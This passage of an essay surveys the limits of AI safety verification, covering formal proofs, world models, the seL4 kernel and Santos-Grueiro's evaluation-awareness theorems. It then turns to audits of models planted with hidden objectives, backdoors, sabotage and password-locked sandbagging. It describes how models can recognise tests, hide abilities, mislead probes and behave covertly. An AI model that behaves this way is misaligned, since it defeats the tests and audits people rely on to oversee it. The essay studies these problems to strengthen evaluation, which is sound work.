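*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025), another single-author preprint, proves a result that is easier to defend. The proof turns a logical formula into a system that acts safely exactly when its input makes the formula true. The system is therefore safe on every input exactly when the formula is always true, and checking that is coNP-complete, about as hard as the ReLU question. Yao says the problem stays this hard if the verifier allows a small error rate, as long as that rate is below the smallest nonzero failure rate the system could have. If the verifier allows a higher rate, representative random tests can help, however complicated the system is.

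Yao's claim that safe ReLU networks have "measure zero" is much weaker. It means they take up no volume in the space of possible parameter settings, so a random setting has no chance of being safe. The proof sketch assumes that a tiny change to the parameters can always make a safe network unsafe. But suppose outputs above 1 are unsafe and a network's outputs all stay below 0.5. Sufficiently small changes to its parameters will leave it safe, so the safe networks around it take up some volume. In Yao's own simulation, 186 of 50,000 random linear systems (0.372%) also met the safety threshold, but none should have if safe systems there had measure zero.

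*AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* collects many of these hardness results. It also cites Bergsträßer and colleagues (2026), who found that checking even simple properties of an idealised kind of transformer, the design behind most language models, can require exponentially large amounts of memory. The paper acknowledges that such results concern the worst case and that a restricted system may be easy to verify. Its argument therefore supports the claim that no general procedure can certify every system across open-ended use, which is narrower than the claim in its title. Developers who need a proof can choose a system that is easy to check, although it may be less capable.

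### Proofs about a model of the world

Dalrymple and colleagues (2024) proposed an approach called Guaranteed Safe AI, which makes the assumptions behind a proof explicit. It has three parts:

- A world model describes mathematically how the AI system's actions affect its surroundings.
- A safety specification states which effects are acceptable.
- A verifier produces a proof, which others can check, that the system meets the specification in the world model. The guarantee may be a limit on the probability of harm.

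The British research funding agency ARIA put £59 million into a programme built on these ideas, called Safeguarded AI.

Suppose the company specifies that its purchasing agent may pay only accounts registered to approved suppliers, and someone proves that the agent meets this condition. A forger then persuades the bank to give him control of the paper supplier's account. The world model doesn't represent who controls the account, so the proof still holds for the model. The agent pays $1,200 into the registered account, and the forger withdraws it.

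A world model can merge different states safely if it is pessimistic enough. Let *h(s)* be the model's representation of a real state *s*. A proof of safety in the model carries over to the real system if the model meets two conditions. It must allow a move from *h(s)* to *h(t)* whenever the real system can move from *s* to *t*, and it must count *h(s)* as unsafe if any real state with that representation is unsafe. Any real sequence of events that ended in an unsafe state would then have a matching sequence in the model, which the proof has ruled out. With a pessimistic model of the bank account, the verifier would fail to find a proof, but the company would at least know that it needs another safeguard, such as telephoning suppliers before paying them.

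The proof of the seL4 microkernel succeeded, but its model left something out. A microkernel is the small central part of an operating system that controls which programs can use which parts of the computer. In 2009 a team led by Gerwin Klein completed a proof that seL4's code, about 8,700 lines of C, behaves as its specification requires. Later work proved that, under stated conditions, seL4 prevents information from leaking between programs that are supposed to be isolated. This is one of the strongest guarantees anyone has achieved for software in practical use.

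The model used in the proofs about leaks didn't include how long operations take. Processors keep recently used data in a small, fast memory called a cache. A spying program can fill the cache with its own data, wait for another program to run, and then time how long the data takes to read back. Slow reads reveal which parts of the cache the other program used, which is sometimes enough to reconstruct a secret key. The model treated hardware states that differed only in cache contents as identical, so the proofs were correct but didn't cover this leak. Researchers working on seL4 measured such leaks and developed ways to reduce them, including clearing or dividing up the caches, but these depend on the processor providing the necessary controls.

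Andrew Dickson raised the general form of this problem in his 2024 essay *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*. He argued that proofs apply to symbolic models, so we shouldn't expect them to provide strong guarantees about what AI systems do in the physical world. For example, proving that a machine for making DNA will never produce anything dangerous would require a sufficiently accurate model of how DNA affects the human body, which nobody has. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* gives a related example in which an AI system helps a drug company optimise an interaction between proteins. The work is harmless as far as anyone knows, but a new pathogen later turns out to rely on a very similar interaction.

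Supporters of Guaranteed Safe AI can reply that they never promised a guarantee independent of the model. Engineers also design bridges using approximate models, and add safety margins to allow for error. Critics can also examine an explicit model and point out what is missing, as they did with seL4. This reply is convincing for tasks with well-understood physics, such as keeping the voltage in a power grid within limits. It is a much weaker answer to Dickson's point about biology, where nobody knows how large the safety margin should be. An intelligent opponent makes the problem worse because they can look for whatever the model omits, and a misaligned AI system might do the same.

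### Proving the wrong thing

Even when the world model is accurate, a proof can also fail to guarantee what people wanted if the specification is incomplete. Suppose the specification for a sorting program requires only that it return a list in increasing order. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and the proof is trivial. The specification also has to require that the output contain the same items as the input, each the same number of times. Sorting is simple enough that people can notice the omission and fix it.

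Gaps in a specification of human values are harder to see. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient* points out that people disagree about what an AI system should do, and that even one person's behaviour is incomplete evidence of what they want. Values also change over time, and AI systems may help change them. If dealing with AI systems every day leads many people to accept the systems' decisions, a specification written earlier may no longer match what they want. Updating it could also be a mistake if the systems themselves caused the change.

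The paper requires developers to set the specification in advance. Otherwise anyone could call a harmful result "unintended" afterward, and no test or proof could establish alignment beforehand. But setting the specification in advance also locks in any mistakes it contains. A verifier checks only the stated condition, so someone has to compare the specification with actual cases and check whether it classifies them correctly.

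These difficulties are less serious for a guarantee that covers only part of what people want. The company doesn't need a theory of human values to specify that its agent may pay out no more than $10,000 a day without a human signature. A filter can enforce the limit, and a proof of a few lines can show that every payment goes through the filter. The agent might still pay the forged $1,200 invoice. But if the filter runs as specified and the agent can't move money any other way, the company will lose at most $10,000 a day to forged invoices paid without a human signature.

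## When the system can tell a test from ordinary use

A supervisor who gives up on a guarantee can still estimate how often her purchasing agent fails, but only if the agent treats her test invoices like any others. Suppose the accounts software reserves supplier numbers beginning with 9 for trials, so every invoice she makes up has one. One agent refuses all forgeries, while another refuses only forgeries with these numbers. She sends each agent 3,000 forgeries, and they refuse every one. She concludes with 95% confidence that neither would pay more than about one forgery in a thousand, but the second agent pays every forgery it receives in ordinary use.

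Her evidence is the same for both agents, but the second can easily tell her test invoices from ordinary ones. A larger sample wouldn't help, because every test invoice would have the same kind of number. Random sampling finds most faults about as often as they occur in use, but it never finds a fault that occurs only outside tests.

Evaluation awareness means that a system's behaviour depends on signs that it is being tested. It doesn't require an intention to deceive. The agent may look for forgeries only among supplier numbers beginning with 9 because all the forgeries in its training had such numbers. Or it may work out that someone is checking and change its behaviour. Santos-Grueiro covers both with one definition, since they produce the same behaviour during the test.

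### Santos-Grueiro's theorem

In his single-author preprint of February 2026, Santos-Grueiro makes three assumptions:

- The evaluator observes the system only in a finite set of histories, where a history is a sequence of inputs and the system's replies.
- Some of the systems under consideration can base their behaviour on a sign correlated with the evaluation, such as the supplier number.
- Two of these systems behave identically in every history the evaluator observes and differently in some others.

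The theorem states that the evaluation can't distinguish those two systems, so nobody can use it to identify which one they have.

For the proof, let *z* be the sign that the system receives, and let π be its rule for choosing actions. The probability that the evaluation produces a particular history, with inputs *o₁*, *o₂*, … and actions *a₁*, *a₂*, …, is the average over *z* of this product:

∏ *P*(*oᵢ* | earlier steps) × π(*aᵢ* | earlier steps, *oᵢ*, *z*)

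The first factor describes how the evaluator chooses inputs. Neither it nor the distribution of *z* during the evaluation depends on which system she is testing. The second factor is the same for both systems because they behave identically in all the histories she observes. Each history therefore has the same probability under both systems, and so does any score she calculates from the histories.

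The third assumption contains most of the conclusion. The proof doesn't use the second assumption or need the number of histories to be finite. The second assumption does make the third easier to believe, because one obvious way for two systems to agree in every test and differ elsewhere is for one of them to respond to a sign of testing. The theorem rules out a correct verdict on alignment only when the cell that the two systems share is mixed.

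Santos-Grueiro illustrates the theorem with a simulated robot that crosses a 10-by-10 grid and has to avoid lava. Blue guardrails surround the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts, but in only half of the layouts in ordinary use. One robot always avoids the lava. The other takes a safe path when it detects enough guardrails and a dangerous shortcut when it doesn't. Over 100,000 runs for each robot in each setting, they failed at these rates:

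| Robot | Failures in tests | Failures in ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Always avoids lava | 0.009% | 0.024% |
| Takes the shortcut without guardrails | 0.008% | 48.381% |

He wrote the rules for both robots, so the figures don't measure how often real systems behave this way. They show how much the results depend on the choice of tests. If half the test layouts had lacked guardrails, the second robot would have passed ten tests in a row only about 0.1% of the time. He also made a small language model whose behaviour depended on a sign of testing, which shows that such models can exist but not how often ordinary training produces them.

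Santos-Grueiro describes his theorem as conditional. If there were good reason to consider only very simple systems, such as ones that can't represent their context, testers might be able to identify the system. He doesn't claim that good behaviour in a test is a sign of deception. In his view, tests can find failures and measure performance under the conditions they cover, but it is a mistake to treat that performance as proof of how the system behaves everywhere.

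### How much a test gives away

If the supervisor removes the special supplier numbers, the second agent can no longer use them. More generally, making tests resemble ordinary use limits how differently any system can behave in the two settings. *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026), another single-author preprint from February, gives a formula for this limit. It uses the term "regime leakage" for the signs that distinguish the two settings.

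Let *R* be the setting, either test or use, and let *Z* be everything the system observes. The mutual information *I(Z; R)* measures how much *Z* reveals about *R*, and it is zero if the two settings look exactly alike. If the loss from any action lies between 0 and *B*, then:

difference in expected loss ≤ *B* × √(2 × *I(Z; R)*)

The system learns about the setting only through *Z*, so its actions can't carry more information about the setting than *Z* does. When test and use are equally likely, that information limits, by a standard inequality, the total variation distance between the system's actions in the two settings. The difference in expected loss is at most *B* times that distance.

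For example, suppose 60% of test invoices and 40% of ordinary ones are for a whole number of dollars. The mutual information from one invoice is then about 0.02. If each mishandled invoice counts as a loss of 1, the formula limits the difference in failure rates to about 20 percentage points. For an agent that mishandles 1% of test invoices, the formula therefore allows a failure rate of up to 21% in use. The true limit is only 1.5%, because neither kind of amount is more than 1.5 times as common in use as in tests.

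Weak signs become more useful as they accumulate. An agent that sees one of these invoices can guess the setting correctly 60% of the time. If it remembers 25 independent invoices from the same setting, it can guess correctly about 85% of the time. An agent may therefore recognize a long test even though no single invoice looks suspicious.

Santos-Grueiro allows the loss from an action to differ between test and use, but the theorem's proof works only if the loss is the same in both. Suppose the agent pays 1% of forgeries in both settings, but a test payment moves no money. The company then loses money only in use, and the test may reveal nothing. To apply the theorem, the supervisor has to score a test payment as if it had moved real money.

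Even then, a small difference doesn't mean the agent is safe, because an agent that pays every forgery in both settings has a difference of zero. The supervisor also usually can't calculate *I(Z; R)*, which Santos-Grueiro acknowledges is generally intractable for long, complicated histories like those of a language model.

Making tests realistic also conflicts with testing the cases that matter most. Suppose 1% of ordinary invoices are forged, every test invoice is forged, and half the invoices the agent receives are tests. An agent that recognises a forgery can then be 99% sure that it is being tested. To avoid this, the supervisor would have to mix her forgeries with genuine invoices at the ordinary rate, so 3,000 forgeries would require a test of 300,000 invoices. The problem is worse for an invoice with an instruction to empty the company's bank account, for example, because such invoices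 hardly ever arrive outside a test.

Another option is to leave the signs in the test and train the system to ignore them. Santos-Grueiro tried this on two open-weight language models, one Qwen and one Llama, with three faults that each appeared only in a particular context. The models agreed with a flat-earther, wrote insecure code when the prompt gave a certain year, or revealed a memorised secret in "debug mode". During training, he penalised internal features that a small classifier could use to tell the contexts apart.

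In five of the six combinations of model and fault, at least one penalty strength suppressed the fault. The exception was insecure code in the Qwen model, which no strength suppressed. In the Llama model, all three faults disappeared at one strength and came back at a higher one, so a developer couldn't rely on increasing the penalty. He also measured each fault with a single fixed prompt, which gives little evidence about how the models would respond to other prompts. He concludes that the method makes it harder, but not impossible, for a model to respond to the context.

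### Why a failed test doesn't prove inability

The supervisor might try to show that her agent can't tell tests from ordinary invoices, and so can't treat them differently. But Mahran shows that behavioural tests are much better at proving that a system can make a distinction than at proving that it can't.

He compares the distinctions drawn by an examinee, the system under test, with those drawn by its evaluator. The examinee is at least as sharp as the evaluator if it distinguishes every pair of inputs that the evaluator distinguishes. Four invoices are enough to show the results. Each is either a test or real, and is for either $300 or $800. The agent has to send back an invoice that its evaluator can't distinguish from the one it received, which Mahran calls an echo test. Three agents give these replies:

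| Invoice sent | Agent that tells all four apart but hides it | Agent that reads only the amount | Agent that misreads $800 as $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Test, $300 | Real, $300 | Real, $300 | Real, $300 |
| Real, $300 | Real, $300 | Real, $300 | Real, $300 |
| Test, $800 | Real, $800 | Real, $800 | Real, $300 |
| Real, $800 | Real, $800 | Real, $800 | Real, $300 |

Suppose a clerk grades the replies by looking only at the amounts. The agent that hides its ability passes the test on all four invoices, with the same replies as the agent that reads only the amount. By Theorem 7, an examinee at least as sharp as its evaluator can always do this. It can work out what the evaluator perceives and ignore everything else, so it can copy any agent that responds only to what the evaluator perceives. It can also pass any test the evaluator can grade, provided every question has an acceptable reply.

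The agent that misreads $800 can't avoid failing, because it has to give a $300 invoice and an $800 invoice the same reply, and no reply is correct for both. More generally, if two inputs look the same to an examinee and no reply is acceptable for both, the examinee fails on at least one of them when the evaluator tries both (Theorem 9).

Now suppose the supervisor grades the replies herself. She knows which invoices are tests, and she requires the agents to say correctly whether each invoice is a test, as well as to give the right amount. The agent that hides its ability and the one that reads only the amount both fail on the two test invoices, again with identical replies. If the first agent had tried, it would have passed and the supervisor would have known that it could recognise her tests, but she can't tell from its failure whether it could.

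Corollary 11 combines the two theorems. If the evaluator tries every input, and the examinee has an available reply for each distinction she draws, a pass on the echo test proves that the examinee is at least as sharp as she is. For a failure to prove that the examinee confuses some pair of inputs she distinguishes, it must be cooperative, meaning that it knows which distinctions she draws and passes whenever it can. An examinee that chooses replies at random might pass by luck, but Mahran shows that repetition makes this unlikely. If it confuses two inputs that the evaluator distinguishes, and she tries each of them five times, its chance of passing every time is less than 0.1%.

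A cleverer evaluator can't always solve the problem. According to Corollary 17, an examinee that is at least as sharp as some other agent can copy that agent exactly, and then nobody can distinguish the two from their behaviour. If the copy is imperfect, an evaluator can detect this only on an input where the two replies look different to her. Even that wouldn't prove that the examinee was hiding anything, because it might be a different honest agent. She also can't treat failures as a sign of concealment, because the clerk in the example would then accuse the agent that misreads $800 and clear the one that is hiding its ability.

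These results show what an examinee could do, but not whether any real system does it. Mahran notes that a suitable rule for replying may exist even if the examinee can't find or compute it, and that an examinee has to know how a weaker agent behaves in order to copy it. Like his lemma about cells, the results don't cover examinees that remember earlier questions. Further training may bring out an ability that a system was hiding, and the corollary doesn't rule this out, because training changes the system.

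### Recognising a test and acting on it

A model that isn't cooperating may hide its ability to recognise tests, so any measurement of that ability is a minimum. *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (Needham, Edkins and colleagues, 2025) asked models to judge whether each of 1,000 prompts and transcripts, drawn from 61 datasets, came from a test or from ordinary use. Given one random example of each kind, Gemini 2.5 Pro would rate the test as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for a human baseline.

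These models are now more than a year old, and later ones may do better. Chaudhary and colleagues (2025), in a study Santos-Grueiro reviews, examined the internal states of open-weight models and found that recognition of tests increased predictably with model size.

Needham and colleagues use "evaluation awareness" to mean only that a model recognises a test. But a model can recognise a test and still behave as it always does, and it can respond to a sign of testing without mentioning it. If the purchasing agent writes "this looks like a trial invoice" in a fifth of its tests, the supervisor can compare the agent's behaviour in those tests with its behaviour in the rest. Finding no difference wouldn't show that suspecting a test has no effect, because the agent may have suspected one in the rest too and not written it down.

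A better experiment is to give a model the same task with and without signs of testing, choosing the version at random. If the model behaves differently between the two versions, the signs caused the difference. If it doesn't, the supervisor has learned only that the model doesn't respond to the signs she removed, and there may be others she hasn't noticed.

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, looked for such an effect in a joint study with OpenAI. In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) trained models to reason about rules against covert actions, such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then ran the models through 26 evaluations with more than 180 environments, chosen to be very different from the training. The rate of covert actions by OpenAI's o3 model fell from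 13% to 0.4%.

The models often wrote in their reasoning that they might be in an alignment test. The researchers also reported causal evidence that this belief reduced covert actions and that its absence increased them. They therefore couldn't rule out that the models improved partly because they recognised the tests. If so, 0.4% measures how the trained model behaves in tests, and its rate of covert actions in ordinary use could be higher.

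Evaluation awareness makes test results unreliable, but it can make a model look worse as well as better. Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *StealthEval*, rewrote test prompts to look more like ordinary requests without changing the task. On average, honest answers increased by about 5% and deceptive ones fell by about 12%. A model may do worse in tests than in use if it plays a deceptive role because a prompt looks like a contrived exercise.

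### From test results to a safety case

AI developers have begun to present evidence of this kind in safety cases, a practice that comes from safety-critical industries. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context.

OpenAI set out guidelines for safer reinforcement learning on September 29, 2026. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, the company called safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it would be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not internal or external deployment. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) listed safety cases among the processes the company had introduced.

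The most direct argument for a safety case is that a system behaved well in tests and will therefore behave well in use. This assumes that the tests are representative and that the system doesn't respond to any remaining differences between tests and use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a case from July in which the first assumption failed. Employees using a new model for long tasks observed failures that pre-deployment tests hadn't captured, and OpenAI paused access.

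Such failures can happen without any evaluation awareness, because a short test can miss a problem that appears only in a long task. OpenAI turned the failures into new tests, and reports that improving the model's performance on them led to safer behaviour in use. This is some evidence that the tests were representative, but it comes from the developer and concerns kinds of failure that had already occurred.

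Developers may also use results from a smaller system to draw conclusions about a larger one. In August 2026, OpenAI kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold while it used smaller-scale training and evaluations to assess how models behaved and check its safeguards. This is a sensible precaution, but applying the results to the larger run assumes that they would still hold at that scale. If models get better at recognising tests as they grow, a small model may behave the same in tests and in use while a larger one trained the same way doesn't.

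A developer could measure directly whether a model recognises tests. The Indian Express reports that the September guidelines recommend tracking this recognition and setting thresholds that block further progress. Exceeding a threshold is good evidence of a problem, but staying below it is reassuring only if the model reveals when it recognises a test, which is the cooperation that Corollary 11 requires.

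The same assumption matters whenever a developer argues that a model is safe because it lacks a dangerous ability. Mahran concludes that if the only evidence is behavioural, such a safety case has to assume that the model cooperated with the tests. A developer might have good reasons to believe this, for example that the model is too weak to recognise a dangerous-capability test or has no reason to do badly on one. But the safety case should state those reasons, because low scores don't show that the model cooperated.

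A sandbox that a model can't escape protects people whatever the model's goals are, but if the only evidence that it's secure comes from models trying to escape, the case for containment still depends on their cooperation. OpenAI says it relies heavily on sandboxes during training because it can't yet fully rely on alignment to prevent harm. It checks them by having teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet or get past other security boundaries. A successful escape reveals a weakness, but a failed attempt is evidence that the sandbox is secure only if the models tried as hard as they could.

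Isolation can also make a test easier to recognise. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, so a model that later finds it can reach the internet has a strong clue that it is no longer in training. As models gain broader access, OpenAI relies less on sandboxes and more on alignment and system-level controls. Evidence of alignment from the sandbox therefore matters more, even though the models no longer operate under the conditions in which it was gathered. OpenAI requires a safety review before a model moves to the next stage, and its employees use models for practical work before wider release. In July, OpenAI found the failures its tests had missed through this internal use.

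## What interpretability access adds

A system that recognises a test can change its behaviour, but its weights are the same as in ordinary use. Interpretability access means being able to read those weights, or the activations (the numbers a network computes while it handles an input), and analyse what they represent. The agent that refuses only forgeries with supplier numbers beginning with 9 gave the supervisor the same 3,000 refusals as an agent that refuses every forgery. If the two agents run the same code, their weights must differ, because only one agent's refusals depend on the 9.

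A verifier can therefore always tell two such agents apart if it has the weights, the code, any random seed and anything else that affects what they do. Mahran notes that one can define an agent as the bare model or as the whole deployed system, including its prompt, tools and decoding procedure. If the purchasing agent checks suppliers against a list that a clerk can edit, its weights alone don't determine which invoices it will pay.

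### What a probe leaves out

Nobody can judge a large network by looking at billions of numbers, so people use tools that summarise them. A common one is a probe, a small classifier trained to predict a fact from the activations, such as whether an invoice is forged. The supervisor reads the probe's output instead of the activations. The probe is therefore another evidence map, whose cells group activations that produce the same output, so aliasing can return.

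Mahran's Corollary 16 describes what a probe's readings can show. Let φ(*s*) be the model's representation of input *s*, and let *p* be the probe. If *p*(φ(*s₁*)) and *p*(φ(*s₂*)) differ, then φ(*s₁*) and φ(*s₂*) must differ too, because one representation can't give two readings. But matching readings prove that the representations are the same only if the probe always gives different readings for different representations.

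Suppose the purchasing agent represents each invoice with two numbers, and the probe reads only the first:

| Invoice | Wrong letterhead | New bank account | Probe's reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Crude forgery | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Careful forgery | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The probe proves that the agent distinguishes the crude forgery from the genuine invoice, but it gives the careful forgery and the genuine invoice the same reading, even though the agent distinguishes them by the bank account. A probe that returned both numbers would lose no information here. In a real network, the activations at a single point may contain thousands of numbers, and a probe that reduces them to one will merge many different representations. A probe that returned them all would leave the supervisor with her original problem. It would also cover only one point in the network, and the agent might represent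 the distinction elsewhere.

A positive reading can mislead her as well. If all the forgeries used to train the probe were printed in blue ink, the probe may have learned to detect blue ink. Its readings would still prove that the agent represents the two groups of invoices differently, but not that it recognises forgery or that the difference affects what it pays.

### Finding "forged" in the purchasing agent

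If the agent works from the clerk's form, a genuine and a forged invoice with the same entries produce the same activations, so there is no "forged" feature to find. If the agent reads the whole invoice, such a feature may exist, and finding it can give the supervisor information she can't get from her ledger.

Suppose the agent pays a forgery. It may have noticed nothing wrong, or it may have recognised the forgery and paid anyway. The ledger shows the same $1,200 in both cases. If a probe she has good reason to trust indicates "forged" at the moment of payment, it becomes much more likely that the agent recognised the forgery. The company would then have a reason to stop using the agent. If the agent had simply missed the forgery, it might only need better training in spotting them.

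If she finds a pattern of activations that seems to stand for "forged", she can also add it while the agent reads a genuine invoice with an ordinary supplier number. If the agent then refuses to pay, she has some evidence that recognising a forgery makes it refuse outside her tests too. If it pays, either its refusals depend on something else, such as the 9, or she has found the wrong pattern. She can therefore learn something about how the agent would treat real forgeries before one arrives.

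### When nobody can extract the answer

The weights may determine the answer to a question even though no feasible analysis can extract it. Similarly, the product of two primes determines what those primes are, but nobody knows a practical way for an ordinary computer to find them if each has several hundred digits.

*Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proves that, under standard cryptographic assumptions, whoever trains a classifier, such as a neural network, can plant a behaviour in it that no efficient test can detect. For some training methods, this is true even of tests with full access to the weights and training data.

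The theorem concerns someone who deliberately hides a behaviour, so it matters most to a company that buys its agent from a supplier it doesn't trust. It rules out the general claim that a verifier with limited computing power can find any flaw once it has the weights, but it doesn't show that ordinary training produces flaws hidden in this way.

### Auditing models with planted flaws

Researchers can measure how much internal access helps in practice by planting a flaw in a model and asking auditors who don't know what it is to find it. Anthropic researchers did this in *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks, Treutlein and colleagues, 2025). They trained a model to exploit errors in reward models, the programs that score a model's answers during training, and to conceal that it was doing so. Three of the four teams that investigated the model found the objective.

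The three successful teams had the model's weights and its training data. Between them, they analyzed internal features, searched the data and used prompts designed to make the model reveal itself. The fourth team, which could only query the model, failed. This is evidence that deeper access helps, but one game with four teams can't show whether the weights or the training data mattered more, and an outside auditor may get only one of them.

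Anthropic later tried to automate this work. *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (Bricken, Wang et al., 2025) reports that one AI agent found 7 of 10 planted behaviours by holding hundreds of probing conversations with each model. Another agent, which could also analyse data and use interpretability tools, succeeded in 13% of its attempts at the hidden-objective game. The agents had different tasks, so these figures don't show that conversation works better.

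In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) ran a controlled comparison in which the same auditor examined the same models with different tools. They planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, an open-weight language model, including flattery, a secret preference for Russia's geopolitical interests, and a habit of writing code that passes only the given tests. They planted each behaviour in two ways, by training the model either on conversations that demonstrated it or on documents that described it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways, which gave 56 models.

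The auditor was an AI agent running on Claude Haiku 4.5. It could chat with the model and, in most conditions, had one extra tool. After each investigation it made ten guesses, and a language model judged whether any of them described the planted behaviour. It investigated every model 16 times with each tool. These were some of its overall success rates:

| Tool added to ordinary chat | Uses model's internals? | Success rate |
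|---|---|---|
| None | No | 35.5% |
| Second AI model writes many texts for the model to continue | No | 58.0% |
| Second AI model sets up conversations in which the model writes the user's next message | No | 53.2% |
| Second AI model writes many openings that the model's replies must begin with | No | 51.6% |
| Changing activations to make the model more honest | Yes | 22.3% |

The three best tools didn't use the model's internals. They needed more access than an ordinary customer usually has, since a customer can't normally make a model write the user's side of a conversation.

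These tools partly worked by recovering traces of the training data. Having the model continue raw text succeeded most often with models trained on documents, with a success rate of 86.6% for those with the weaker training against confession. One model gave only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers and behaved normally with everyone else. When the auditor made it write user messages, it invented users who said they worked at Anthropic, so the auditor tested how it treated such users. None of the five internal tools helped find that behaviour.

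In models that were trained on documents and had the weaker training against confession, internal tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. One of those models was sceptical of AI regulation when it discussed specific laws. With chat alone, the auditor discovered this in 1 of 16 attempts. With a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into features that people can label, it succeeded in 8. With an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations, it succeeded in 14. Two of the prompting tools did slightly better, with 15 each. In models with the stronger training against confession, internal tools lowered the average success rate by nearly 4 percentage points.

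The auditor often received useful evidence and failed to act on it. For example, in the model that wrote code only to pass tests, the sparse autoencoder found features about the input and output formats of programming problems. This was a good clue, but the auditor asked generic questions about puzzles and coding and missed the behaviour. In other cases the evidence was false. When the auditor used the tool for making models more honest, the models often reported faults they didn't have. A more capable auditor might make better use of good clues, so these results don't set a permanent limit on internal tools.

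*Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues, 2025) found a similar order. The researchers trained models to use a piece of information, such as a secret word or the user's gender, while denying that they had it. A smaller language model then tried to guess the secret. Access to the models' internal features consistently improved its guesses, but making a model continue a sentence that began with an admission worked better. The researchers reasoned that a model must represent a secret internally to act on it. Their results suggest that getting the model to state the secret can still be easier than recognising it in the activations.

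Some planted flaws are easy to find because the model doesn't try to hide them. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) tested Anthropic's usual audit on models trained to sabotage the company but not to conceal it. A person working with an auditing agent identified all three saboteurs and flagged neither of two harmless models. This is reassuring about overt sabotage, but it is little evidence that the audit would catch a model trying to pass it.

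It isn't clear whether planted flaws are easier or harder to find than flaws that arise by accident. Sheshadri and colleagues warn that narrow training may change a small and easily recognised part of a model's representations, while a flaw that develops during ordinary training may be more spread out. But a model with an accidental flaw has had no special training against admitting it.

### When the auditors lost

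The UK AI Security Institute tested whether auditors could detect sandbagging, which means deliberately underperforming on a test. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025) describes a game in which one team prepared five models and another had to work out which were sandbagging. Two of them were. Cedar imitated a much weaker model on most tasks unless its prompt contained a password, and Oak underperformed only on hacking challenges. The other three were harmless, but the first team had given two of them odd habits, such as using too many double negatives, to mislead the auditors.

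In the first phase, the auditors had 160 person-hours to read transcripts, try different prompts and use probes for deception. They classified one of five models correctly. They missed Cedar, named it as the only model that should be deployed, and flagged all three harmless models. One of these was a copy of their weak comparison model with extra layers that did nothing. They put the chance that it was sandbagging at 95%, although the game's scoring rules gave them a reason to exaggerate.

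The probe results for Cedar were correct. Its deception scores were high across many tasks, and no other model showed the same pattern. But double negatives also triggered the probes, and the auditors couldn't establish what the probes were detecting, so they relied on transcripts and prompts instead. The different readings did show that the models differed internally, as Corollary 16 implies, but the auditors had difficulty working out whether that difference was deception.

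In the second phase, the auditors had another 80 person-hours and could train the models. They trained a model repeatedly on one correct solution to a task and checked whether its scores on that task rose. Cedar's scores rose sharply, so they identified it. They classified one other model correctly, clearing it as harmless, but wrongly lowered their suspicion of Oak. They ran out of time before they could try the method on hacking challenges, where it would have raised Oak's score by about 35 percentage points.

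Access to the weights made the difference in this phase because it let the auditors change the model, not because it helped them read it. Training may break even a perfect imitation of a weaker model, and adding random noise to the weights can have a similar effect. Mahran cites a study by Tice and colleagues (2025) that covered 17 combinations of model and benchmark. In all of them, noise significantly improved the scores of models told to underperform. Taylor and colleagues got ambiguous results when they tried a noise method after their game had ended.

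Higher scores after training don't prove that a model was sandbagging, because training can also teach it something new. One harmless model improved by 10 percentage points on difficult science questions, and the auditors still suspected it. Taylor and colleagues conclude that developers can remove sandbagging more reliably than they can detect it, and recommend such training before dangerous-capability tests. They caution that password-locked models may be easier to restore than a model that underperforms for its own reasons. The study had ten models, including those in a trial game, and one team of auditors, so they couldn't estimate how often the methods would succeed.

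### Turning an explanation into a proof

Every audit described so far ended in a judgement that could be wrong. Mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to work out the algorithm a network has learned, can sometimes support a proof instead. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross et al., 2024) develops a method for this on small transformers that had learned to pick the largest number in a list.

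Suppose such a model reads four numbers from 0 to 63. Running it on every possible list would prove how accurate it is, but there are about 16.8 million lists. If a researcher thinks that the model attends most to the largest number and then copies it, a program can check these two steps separately in the weights. The program compares attention for only 4,096 ordered pairs of numbers and checks copying for 64 numbers, then combines the results into a lower limit on the model's accuracy.

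*Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes a general method in which a verifier program takes a network's weights and an explanation that summarizes the network, and returns a worst-case bound on performance. The bound holds even if the explanation is wrong, because the program checks the explanation against the weights. If the explanation leaves out something important, the program has to allow for the worst that the missing part could do, and the bound will be low. A better explanation gives a higher bound, a shorter proof, or both.

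The models in the original study had one layer and lacked some standard parts of a language model. According to the study, the main obstacle to proofs about larger models is "compounding structureless errors". Real weights never match a simple explanation exactly, and the proof has to assume that all the small discrepancies add up in the most harmful way. Over many layers, the total can become so large that the proof guarantees nothing.

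Later work has also used small networks. Wu and colleagues (2024) studied networks with one hidden layer that had learned to combine pairs of the 120 ways of rearranging five objects. With their explanation, they could guarantee at least 95% accuracy for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time it would take to check all 14,400 pairs. This guarantee still allows errors on up to 720 pairs.

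### Interpretability in system cards

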